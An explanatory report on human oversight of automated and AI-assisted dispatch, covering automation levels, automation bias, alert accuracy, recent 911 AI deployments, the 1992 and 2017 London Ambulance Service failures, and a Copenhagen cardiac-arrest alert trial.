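# Human oversight of AI-assisted dispatch in city services: what operators must see and be able to override

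## What does an automated dispatch system decide, and where does a person come in?

Dispatch means matching a limited number of crews, vehicles or inspectors to the events that need them. Cities and counties do this for emergency calls, and do something similar when they space out buses, schedule inspections or warn residents of danger. Emergency centres commonly use computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software that records calls, tracks vehicles and proposes or assigns a response. Some centres have recently added artificial intelligence (AI) that transcribes speech, translates, answers certain calls or flags particular conditions.

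A person can usually reject what the software proposes, and officials tend to mean this when they speak of human oversight. Whether it protects anyone depends on what that person can see when deciding and what the controls let them change. Oversight can fail because people accept wrong advice or because they reject correct advice, and a centre that trains its staff only to be suspicious may replace the first failure with the second.

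Three parties share control of an automated dispatch system. The operator is the call-taker, dispatcher, transit supervisor or alert reviewer on shift, who handles individual cases. The administrator is the public official who sets how the software behaves in all cases, such as which calls it may handle. The supplier builds and maintains the software. A recommendation is an action the software proposes and a person may accept or reject. An override is a person's decision to replace, change or stop what the software proposed or did.

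### One call, step by step

Suppose someone calls to report that a man has collapsed outside a railway station.

The first step is answering the call. The telephone system places it in a queue, along with a number and an estimated location, and a call-taker picks up. Software can pick up instead, or ask the caller a first question while all the call-takers are busy. Until a person or software answers, the centre cannot tell which of the waiting calls is urgent. In Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, Alex Dizengof, a cofounder of Carbyne, which supplies the city's 911 software, says a rush-hour crash would bring in hundreds of calls about the same crash, and a person calling about a heart attack went to the back of the queue.

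The call-taker then classifies the incident. They ask where the man is, what happened and whether he is awake and breathing, then enter a code for the type of incident. Every later step uses this code, even if it is wrong. Many ambulance services script the interview so that the software derives the code from the answers. Newer tools can also transcribe the caller's words on the screen, highlight some of them or propose a code. The call-taker contributes by noticing details that the form has no field for. For example, a caller may answer that the man is breathing while describing the occasional gasps of someone whose heart has stopped.

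Ranking follows almost mechanically from the call's code. The computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system looks up the code's priority and sorts the open incidents. An administrator approved the priority table long before the call, so on most calls nobody on shift decides the ranking. A dispatcher who notices something odd can move an incident up or down, if the software permits it.

To choose a unit, the software filters out vehicles that are busy or lack the right crew, estimates travel times for the rest, and lists them or highlights one. The dispatcher may know that a street is closed, or that sending a certain ambulance would leave a district without cover. Both the dispatcher and the software rely on the software's record of where the vehicles are. At the London Ambulance Service in 1992, that record became badly inaccurate.

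Sending is technically the smallest step. The software transmits the address to a terminal in the vehicle, either at once or after a dispatcher presses a key. But the step is important for oversight, because correcting an assignment after the ambulance is moving loses time that correcting a proposal would not.

The situation can change after a crew is sent. A second caller may report that the patient is sitting up and talking, a nearer ambulance may come free, or the crew may find a locked gate. Software can continually recalculate the best assignment and propose a swap each time. A dispatcher has to judge whether saving a minute justifies diverting a crew that is already on its way to someone.

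A person who handles one of these steps does not necessarily oversee the others. A dispatcher who confirms an ambulance has checked the choice of vehicle, but the code that put the incident at the top of the list came from an earlier conversation. Software may have already filtered that conversation, and the dispatcher may see only the code.

### Buses, inspections and public alerts

City services without an emergency line follow the same sequence. On a bus route, position reports start it instead of a call. Software compares the reports with the timetable or with the gaps between buses, identifies two buses running too close together, and proposes that the second wait at a stop for ninety seconds. A supervisor passes on the instruction or drops it, the driver follows it or drives on, and the next position report starts the calculation again.

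An inspection department's software uses complaints, permits and past results to rank restaurants and buildings by how likely they are to have a violation. A manager assigns inspectors to the top of the list, and the ranking is then revised based on what they find. A neglected emergency caller usually calls back, but a building far down the list gets no visit, so the department doesn't learn whether its low rank was a mistake.

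A public alert starts with a sensor reading or a field report. A person or the system must decide whether it indicates a flood or a fire, judge how severe it is, choose the area and the channel, send the message, and later update or withdraw it. Sending is the step that differs most from ambulance dispatch. A dispatcher can recall one ambulance by radio, but a warning reaches thousands of people in seconds, and many will act on it before a correction arrives.

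So the same steps apply, but the time for review and how hard a decision is to reverse vary greatly. A manager can take a day to reconsider an inspection list, while a bus supervisor has perhaps a minute before the bus leaves the stop.

### Levels of automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system that independently carries out a function a person used to carry out. A CAD system that sorts incidents by priority meets that definition, whether or not a supplier would call any part of it AI.

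The usual terms for describing how much of a task a machine does come from engineering psychology. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They combined these stages with a ten-level scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. The table applies the scale to one decision, which ambulance to send, using illustrative examples.

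| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The dispatcher asks crews by radio where they are and picks one |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every ambulance on duty |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the three nearest free ambulances |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen highlights Ambulance 12, and the dispatcher enters the assignment by hand |
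| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The dispatcher presses a key and the software sends Ambulance 12 |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Ambulance 12 gets the order after ten seconds unless the dispatcher cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The software sends Ambulance 12 and a notice appears on the dispatcher's screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The dispatcher learns of the assignment by opening the incident record |
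| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | A notice appears only when the predicted arrival is late |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | The dispatcher has neither a notice nor a control |

One system can have different levels of automation at different stages. A centre might let software locate every vehicle automatically (a high level for acquiring information), require a call-taker to confirm each proposed incident code, and keep the choice of ambulance at level 3. Describing such a centre as "having a human in the loop" omits how much is automated at each stage.

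The scale has critics, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Its main weakness is that it uses a single line from no automation to full automation, which implies that a person loses control whenever the machine does more. Automatic vehicle tracking does more of the work than a radio call did, yet the dispatcher has better control of the fleet. The levels are most useful for describing what happens by default at a given step.

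Some experimental evidence suggests that which stage of a task is automated matters as much as how much is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task under various levels of automation, and the experimenters made the automation fail several times. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most while the system worked, but when it failed, people whom the automation had removed from that part of the task recovered less well. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. A less expected result was that performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. A laboratory study of thirty people cannot settle how a dispatch room should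 work, but the trade-off between performance in normal operation and recovery after a failure is directly relevant to anyone considering automating the "send" command.

The most consequential difference on the scale is between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system acts only if a person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless a person vetoes the action. The two behave alike when the operator is paying attention, but when the operator is not, the level 5 system does nothing and the level 6 system goes ahead.

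Suppose, using invented figures, that the software proposes 60 assignments in an hour, 3 of them wrong, and the dispatcher is too busy to look at 12. Under approval, those 12 callers wait for an ambulance, although the proposal was probably fine for nearly all of them. Under veto, 12 ambulances leave without review, and if errors fall evenly, 0.6 of a wrong assignment goes out on average. The veto may well be safer for a cardiac arrest, where minutes decide survival, and approval may well be safer for an evacuation order, since a false one is hard to call back. Under either rule, the record shows little about the quality of the review, because an approval shows only that someone agreed and the absence of a veto doesn't show that anyone looked.

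### Automation bias and the accuracy of alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the software highlights an ambulance on the far side of a closed bridge and the dispatcher sends it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it, as when a call-taker rules out cardiac arrest because no alert appeared.

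The concept is part of a wider account of how people's work with automation goes wrong. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined misuse as overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as neglect of automation that would have helped.

Both faults make it harder to interpret the compliance rate, which agencies like to report. This rate is the share of recommendations that people follow, whether or not the recommendations are right. A 95% rate alone doesn't show whether staff are using an excellent tool or accepting a poor one's recommendations without scrutiny.

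To do that one has to know how accurate the software is, and for alerts this takes several quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of non-events for which the software correctly stays silent. A false alert is an alert for an event that is not happening. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, and it depends on how common the event is. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a proportion *p* of calls that involve the event:

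positive predictive value = *s p* / [*s p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

If a tool with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% screens 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern a cardiac arrest, it will flag 85 of the arrests and miss 15. It will also wrongly flag 3% of the other 9,900 calls, or 297. Call-takers will therefore see 382 alerts, of which only 85 are true, a positive predictive value of 22%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 calls concerned an arrest, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of 76%.

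The phrase "false alarm rate" is therefore ambiguous. A supplier could truthfully report that the tool wrongly flags 3% of calls without an arrest, while staff find that 78% of its alerts are false. Lowering the alert threshold will catch some of the 15 missed arrests but will generally produce more false alerts. Each kind of mistake can lead to one of the two errors of automation bias. Staff may follow the wrong advice in the 297 false alerts, or they may fail to notice the 15 arrests that the tool did not flag.

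### Deployment by December 2026

American emergency centres have taken up AI quickly, though much of this is in work peripheral to dispatch. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The respondents thought it should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. The 42% counts centres that are only piloting or evaluating AI along with those using it on live calls, so the share in daily use is almost certainly lower.

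For oversight, it is useful to separate tools that transcribe or translate calls, which change what an operator knows, from tools that rank calls, route them or send responders, which change what happens to a caller. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a paper from NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, covers both kinds without distinguishing them. It recommends AI for triage (sorting calls by urgency), transcription, translation and reducing the number of non-emergency calls.

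Transcription and translation are easier to defend, but they still affect what a call-taker notices and understands. An NTIA fact sheet describes systems that turn speech into text, translate it immediately and pick out urgent keywords. Highlighting some words draws attention away from the rest, so a call-taker can miss a word that isn't highlighted. A call-taker who does not speak the caller's language also cannot check the translation. The fact sheet quotes Karl Fasold, who directs the New Orleans 911 agency, on using these tools for the initial call and while waiting for translation services to join, which at least limits how long the call-taker relies on machine translation alone.

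AI most plainly takes over conversations on non-emergency lines. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) attributes this to short staffing and a heavy load of non-emergency calls. Westcomm, a regional centre in Massachusetts, planned a phased start with multilingual support, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). NTIA reports that AI tools have cut non-emergency calls by as much as 40% at Jeffcom 911 and by an average of 36% in Monterey County. These large reductions come from two centres in a study based on site visits, interviews and a symposium, and they do not measure how many callers got what they needed.

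New Orleans lets software answer some 911 calls. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the service, explained the rules in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), after a newspaper reported that AI would answer 911 in place of people. The tool answers a call only if someone has already reported a car crash, responders have been told, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of that crash. It asks whether the caller is ringing about the crash at that location. Any reply other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. After a "yes", the tool asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line and tells the rest that they may hang up. OPCD has used the tool since autumn 2023. It logs and records the calls, and its compliance team audits them.

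Accounts differ on whether the AI takes calls from within the radius only when all operators are busy. OPCD's rules include that condition, as do Fasold's *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* and Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Government Technology doesn't mention it and describes anyone within the radius as going straight to the AI. OPCD's rules are the better evidence of how the agency has configured its own system. The drawback of the condition is that a caller who answers "no" rejoins a queue in which no operator was free a moment earlier.

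There is a strong case for using the tool to save call-takers' time. Fasold told Audacy that each crash brings 20 or more calls, and estimated in Government Technology that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day at an agency about 40% short of full staffing. But operators neither approve nor veto what the tool does, because none of them reviews the exchange before the caller hangs up. Only the caller can stop the software during the call, and callers in New Orleans get no explicit notice that they are speaking to an AI.

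In the Bourbon Street attack of January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd. According to Fasold, the first two people to call 911 reached the AI agent, which transferred them to a human, and for roughly 20 seconds the system listed the incident as a hit-and-run crash. Under OPCD's published rules, the tool should answer only when a crash is already on record nearby, and Government Technology does not explain why it answered these calls. The delay was short and the callers did reach a person, but the episode is hard to reconcile with Fasold's assurance in the same article that the AI will never be used for real emergency calls. A rule based on location and an existing report cannot exclude calls about an emergency that resembles a crash or happens near one.

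Fasold is more relaxed about 311, the city's number for information and service requests, where an AI agent is due to start answering calls within months. The agent will give information, which about half of callers want, but will not create service requests. Fasold told Axios (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026) that an error there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas an error on 911 could kill someone. It is sensible to automate first where errors do the least harm, provided that people with emergencies do not call 311.

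AI can be used to analyse emergency calls even when it doesn't answer them. Seattle's fire department used it on medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The department began using AI on live calls in 2023 without having addressed a 2019 memo that warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). Experts have called for the city to suspend the use of AI until it completes a public evaluation. The bias described in the memo would mean that a tool's sensitivity, as used in the worked example above, may differ between groups of callers, and a citywide average would hide that difference.

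Suppliers are building AI into the dispatch software itself. Motorola Solutions advertises AI in call handling, the radio console and CAD as part of its *Dispatcher Assist Suite*, along with transcription and call summaries. The advertising doesn't show how many centres have switched these functions on. But a centre that buys such a package for transcription may also get tools that rank and assign calls, and its settings would then determine whether those tools are used.

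## What happens when operators can no longer correct the system?

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched its control room over fully to a new computer-aided dispatch system. The service covered about 600 square miles and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. By the following afternoon, its staff had gone back to a mixture of computer and manual working. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which was responsible for the service, commissioned an inquiry under Don Page, who ran the ambulance service in South Yorkshire. The *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the software worked no differently on those two days than it had before, but the staff had lost most of their means of correcting it.

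### The change on 26 October

The old control room ran on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form and looked up the location in a map book, and a conveyor belt took the form to a collection point. A colleague there picked out duplicate calls and passed the rest to allocators, who chose an ambulance and kept a box of forms recording each vehicle's location and activity. The process was slow, and managers wanted software to propose the ambulance for most calls, leaving only the most complex cases to a human allocator.

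The system came into use piece by piece during 1992, and by the autumn the control room worked in what the inquiry team called a semi-manual fashion. Calls went into the computer, but printers also produced paper copies. For each of London's three divisions, an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher worked together to update vehicle records by hand and override the software's proposals where necessary.

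Operators had many errors to correct. Radio blackspots and faulty equipment produced wrong vehicle positions, and crews did not always press the buttons that reported their status. Until that October, an error in a formula had kept the software from identifying every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. The software also sometimes failed to find the nearest free ambulance.

On 26 October, managers changed several things at once:

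| | Before | From 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Printed copies and boxes of vehicle forms backed up the screens | No paper backup |
| Choice of ambulance | Staff could override the software's proposal | Staff used only the software's proposals |
| Who allocated | An allocator for each division | Some call-takers as well, if the nearest ambulance was less than 11 minutes away |
| Layout of the room | Allocators worked with radio operators | Allocators sat apart from radio operators and from the staff who dealt with error messages |
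| Area | Three divisions | One operation for the whole of London |

Only the change in the second row banned overriding, which managers had the power to do. The other changes made it harder to notice that anything needed overriding. An allocator beside a radio operator can hear a crew report a different location, and a paper form stays on the desk until someone deals with it. A call-taker still had to accept each proposal before an ambulance went, as at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, but had little to check it against and no alternative to choose.

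South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team concluded that the changes made it "extremely difficult for staff to intervene and correct the system".

### How the errors multiplied

Early on the Monday few incidents were open, and staff coped with the errors. As incidents accumulated, the software had the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles, and the allocators were less able to spot the errors. The software began sending several ambulances to one incident, or sending one from further away than necessary.

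Each mistake tied up vehicles, leaving the software fewer to assign to the next call. It had to search a wider area, and its calculations took longer as the distances grew. Allocators then spent time looking for a suitable vehicle and confirming that they could use it. When an allocator selected an ambulance on the screen, the software blocked everyone else from using it, even if the allocator was still trying to reach the crew. One allocator reportedly assigned ambulances without sending them.

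Meanwhile the software was producing exception messages when events did not match its records, for example when a crew took a different vehicle from the one assigned. These messages were the main way staff could learn of errors and fix them, but the software did not rank them, so a message about a patient with no ambulance could sit among trivial ones. As new messages arrived, older ones scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them. Incidents that crews had already attended also returned to the list awaiting attention, because the software had not received the full sequence of status signals. At one stage the entries moved so fast that allocators lost time trying to keep them on the screen.

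Uncleared messages generated further messages, and the growing queue slowed the whole system. This can happen suddenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff can clear 50 messages an hour. If 40 arrive, there is no queue. If 60 arrive, 10 are left over after the first hour. If each leftover message produces one more every hour, the queue grows by 20 in the second hour and by 40 in the third, although the number of original errors has not risen. At some point the staff emptied the real queue to speed up the computer. That probably increased the number of incidents without an ambulance, because the messages they deleted included real problems.

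People whose ambulance had not come then rang again, adding to the load, and there were too few call-takers to answer them. The average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes on the Monday. Crews who arrived late met angry people. The inquiry team thought frustration may have led crews to press status buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, either of which gave the software more wrong data.

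Crews might have corrected some of this by radio, but managers had told staff to keep voice communication to a minimum. The number of assignments that reached vehicles as data messages rose, which would have looked like an improvement to a manager who watched only that count. Without voice contact, though, nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate assignments among them, which cancelled the benefit.

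Crews and stations had long had some say in which vehicle answered a call, and managers expected the computer to end this. The inquiry team called that expectation "misguided or naive". Staff could still send a different vehicle, but the software could handle their decision only as an exception. An override that may have been sensible for one patient therefore left errors in the data used to dispatch a vehicle to the next.

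The inquiry team found that the computer "did what it had been designed to do" on both days, except that response times were sometimes unacceptable. The design had "fatal flaws", and the main one was that it needed nearly perfect information at all times.

### Demand and the claimed deaths

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found no evidence for the suggestion by the service's managers that the two days had been unusually busy. Ambulances carried fewer emergency patients on each day than on an average day that October. After the team adjusted for the extra repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6% above the month's average. Even the unadjusted total was within the range expected on 95 days out of 100. The surge that managers saw was largely people calling to ask where their ambulance was, so the failure caused most of it.

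Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley told MPs in February that her earlier explanation, that there had been too many calls, was "not strictly accurate", according to Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary debates.

The evidence on deaths is much less clear. Press coverage suggested that the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union stated that it had directly led to patients dying. The inquiry team replied that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them, and it asked media outlets to make this clear. *Safety failure*, a later text on information technology in medicine, still reports that the collapse is believed to have caused about 20 deaths.

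No court or inquiry established that figure. But the coroners' record is weak evidence that nobody came to harm, because it is hard to prove that a particular delay killed someone who was already gravely ill. Hansard records the MP Richard Ottaway naming three constituents who had died after what he called a totally unacceptable wait, but he did not give the dates. Many people waited much longer than usual, and the number who died as a result, if any did, is unknown.

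### Was it only bad software?

There is a good case that the software was to blame. Most prospective suppliers had raised concerns about the timetable, and the ambulance service told them it was not negotiable. It accepted the lowest bid and gave the software work to a small firm with no experience of comparable systems. On the morning of the launch, 81 reported problems were still open. The ambulance service had classified two of them as problems that would severely degrade service and 44 as problems that would mean poorer service to patients. Better software would have frozen less often and found the nearest ambulance more reliably.

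But the same software had run for weeks without a collapse. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found that no relevant change to the system had preceded the failure, and traced the difference to the way the control room worked. Staff returned to semi-manual working on the afternoon of 27 October, and this worked reasonably well for a week. Managers had changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most, and the service also added call-takers afterwards. Still, the quality of the code alone does not easily explain the timing of the collapse.

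Better code would still have received much the same data. The inquiry team believed that wrong vehicle positions or statuses caused most of the wrong allocations, and that the program that chose the ambulance caused fewer. It judged the tracking equipment about as reliable as such equipment could be in a city, where radio signals often fail. Crews attending an emergency will also sometimes forget to press a button. Bottomley told MPs that the system "requires perfect use throughout", which no ambulance service can supply. The objection is partly right, because software that depends on perfect data and handles corrections badly is bad software, but fixing the 81 reported problems would not have corrected either fault.

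The inquiry team recommended that London introduce automation in stages. Everyone it heard from wanted technology to replace the paper system, and it found "very little wrong with the overall concepts", but it objected to introducing them all at once. Its plan started with computerised call-taking and an electronic index of addresses. Allocators would then get reliable information on vehicles and choose which to send. Only after that would the software propose ambulances, at first "only as suggestions to human allocators". Call-takers might eventually send an ambulance on the software's proposal, but only if the ambulance was close and there was total confidence in the proposals. The team said that until location and status data were virtually 100% accurate, automation should assist operators and not replace them.

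At least one large British ambulance service worked roughly as recommended by 1996. Martin, Bowers and Wastell, in *The Interactional Affordances of Technology*, reported on about 40 person-days of observation in a control room serving 2.5 million people. The computer highlighted the nearest free ambulance, and dispatchers often sent it. They also considered whether sending it would leave an area without cover, which side of a motorway a crash was on, and whether the crew had just come from a harrowing incident. Each dispatcher handled one part of the region. Supervisors sat behind them with a view of their screens and could take over a job with a few words. Colleagues also corrected one another's mistakes.

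This service consistently beat its response targets even though second-guessing was routine, which the London managers had expected to slow dispatch down. It was smaller than London's service, and observing a single centre cannot prove that the dispatchers' corrections produced the good results. Martin and colleagues doubted that software could make these decisions alone, because there was no obvious limit to the circumstances that could matter, and staff often settled by discussion how much each one counted.

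### Falling back to paper

On 26 October the computer kept running while its data got worse, but shortly after two in the morning on 4 November it slowed down and then locked up. By then the control room was taking calls on the computer, printing them out and choosing ambulances by contacting the station nearest the incident. Restarting the workstations, as the supplier had taught staff to do, did not help. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had accounted for every call, then switched to paper, telephone and radio. There was little disruption because few calls come in at that hour.

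South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team traced the crash to a few lines of code that a programmer had left in the system by mistake three weeks earlier. Each time the system sent out a vehicle, the code used a little of the server's memory without releasing it, until none was left. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up only for the fully paperless system, which the control room had abandoned the week before. The supplier had never set it up for the version with printers, which everyone had thought of as temporary. There was no record of anyone testing the backup with either version.

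The service then normally worked on paper for years, and McGrath's *The Golden Circle* describes the consequences. The service had removed its conveyor belts when it installed the computers, so it had to employ people to carry handwritten slips across an increasingly crowded and noisy room. In June 1994 an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second public inquiry acknowledged that demand had been unusually high that day, but also found weak management, badly distributed staff and "virtually a complete lack of modern technology". Operators working manually could make every decision, but the service was still too slow.

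In early 1996 the service introduced a computer system for call-taking only, which control-room staff had helped design by testing prototypes. The share of ambulances arriving within 14 minutes rose from an average of 74% in 1995 to 91% in the last quarter of 1996, and the share arriving within 8 minutes rose from 16% to 36%. Extra money, a new control room and changes to how ambulances were allocated also contributed to the improvement. Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, call the later dispatch system much more successful than the 1992 system.

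### New Year's Day 2017

By 2017 London Ambulance Service had a written fallback plan and staff who had practised it, but the plan was not enough when the dispatch system failed at half past midnight on New Year's Day. The service's own *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to a software upgrade about 18 months earlier, which had stopped a database's "recycle bin" from emptying properly. Under the heavy load of New Year's night, managing the bin took up all the system's computing resources.

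Call-takers switched to paper forms and a card index with the same questions for sorting calls by urgency. They concentrated on finding the sickest patients and referred some low-risk callers to NHS 111, the health advice line. Extra clinicians brought in for the holiday watched for patients who were getting worse. But paper was much slower, and calls arrived faster than staff could process them. The service declared a major incident and asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were also busy and could do little. It then had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them.

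The problem was capacity. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and six, or about 125 an hour, but on New Year's Day it regularly takes more than 2,500, or about 417 an hour. Suppose staff working on paper can process 300 an hour, a figure invented for illustration. They would easily keep up on a normal night but would fall behind by about 117 calls an hour on New Year's Day.

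That may be why a later period on paper went well. On 26 April 2017 the service took the system down overnight for maintenance, the upgrade failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 the next afternoon. The service found no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. An exercise at a quiet time can teach staff the procedure, but it cannot show whether they could keep up with calls that way at the busiest time of the year.

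On New Year's Day, the system was available again within 90 minutes, but staff had to enter the paper records into it while calls kept coming, and normal working took another four hours to restore. Cooper (2017), in *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*, reported from an inquest that while the system was down, staff had faxed handwritten notes to the control rooms and had found it harder to tell where ambulances were.

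The inquest concerned a 53-year-old man who had waited almost 50 minutes for an ambulance after the first 999 call. A senior manager from the service called the wait "unacceptable" and said the computer failure and the number of calls had both contributed. The coroner found that the man had died of methamphetamine poisoning, and the inquest heard no evidence that a faster ambulance would have saved him.

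Unplanned outages were a recurring problem at London Ambulance Service, which listed ten between December 2013 and November 2016, lasting from about half an hour to more than six hours. A centre that loses its dispatch system about three times a year should treat manual working as a regular part of the job.

The reviews that followed made 55 recommendations, many of them about small practical matters. Control-room staff and ambulance crews should have regular refresher training in working on paper, because the control room depends on what crews tell it. Staff should have laminated cards showing which form fields they must complete, a measure that an earlier outage had already prompted. Shift managers should check the forms as staff fill them in, and each form should have a unique number so that staff can match it to the right call afterwards.

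Other recommendations deal with capacity. NHS England reviewed the contingency plans and found them not robust enough for a failure at the busiest time of year. It recommended that the service look for a second technical system that could start when the main one stopped. It also recommended shutting down the dispatch system, where possible, to prepare for events such as New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival, and running a national exercise to test whether ambulance services could take one another's calls.

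## Do dispatchers act on advice that is right?

On 26 October 1992, managers in London took away the staff's means of rejecting wrong proposals. Dispatchers who have that means can also reject correct proposals, which leaves the patient no better off than without the software. Two randomised trials on live emergency calls have measured what dispatchers do with advice. One tested alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen, and the other tested a risk score in central Sweden that marked which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. In both trials, whether the dispatcher saw the advice was random, so a difference in results would probably come from the advice and not from the kind of call.

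### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

People whose hearts stop outside hospital need chest compressions within minutes, and often only the caller is there to give them. The dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says, then explain how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In Copenhagen, nurses and paramedics take about 130,000 emergency calls a year. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that they had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

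The city's emergency medical service worked with a start-up on software to detect more cardiac arrests. The software transcribes the conversation and recalculates every second how likely it is that the patient is in cardiac arrest. If the probability passes a fixed threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the alerts on calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the software flagged a call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The researchers later used Denmark's cardiac arrest register to identify the calls about real arrests. Evaluators who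 did not know which alerts had been visible then reviewed those calls.

The trial randomised 5,242 flagged calls. The register confirmed no arrest in 4,283 of them, and the researchers left these out of the main analysis. They also left out 305 calls for other reasons, for example because someone had started CPR before ringing. That left 654 arrests:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
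| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised slightly more arrests, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.15). The last row is clearer evidence that the alerts made little difference. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared or, when it was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. The alert could have saved about 20 seconds but saved only about two.

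Dispatchers missed only 22 arrests while a correct alert was on the screen, so they did not lose a large benefit by disregarding alerts. The software was more sensitive than dispatchers across all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, at 85.0% against 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had heeded every alert, but 32 of those were in the group whose alerts were hidden.

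The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. It analysed only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these unaided, so alerts could improve recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. A standard calculation from the fractions in the table gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. The result is therefore compatible both with no benefit and with alerts preventing most of the misses among these arrests.

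### Why four in five alerts were false

The software had a low positive predictive value, meaning that most of its alerts were false, because few calls concerned a cardiac arrest. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 did, or about one in 152. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, it flagged about 944 of those. With a specificity of 97.4%, it also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366.

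positive predictive value = 944 / (944 + 4,366) = 17.8%

So about 18% of alerts were true, and dispatchers faced more than four false alerts for each true one.

The software wrongly flagged 2.6% of calls without an arrest (a specificity of 97.4%), about six times the dispatchers' rate of 0.4% (a specificity of 99.6%). When dispatchers concluded on their own that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. The software would need a specificity of about 99.4%, at the same sensitivity, for half of its alerts to be correct.

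An alert that is usually false can still be informative. This one raised the probability of cardiac arrest about 27 times, from 0.7% to 18%. But that calculation applies only to a dispatcher who knows nothing else about the call, and in calls about real arrests the alert appeared after about 80 seconds on average. By then the dispatcher may have heard the patient speaking in the background, which makes the alert almost certainly false, or may already suspect an arrest, so the alert adds little information.

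Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more false alerts, increasing the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each of the 54 additional arrests identified. A city with spare ambulances might accept this because every minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival, but one that often runs out might not, because someone else would have to wait for the crew.

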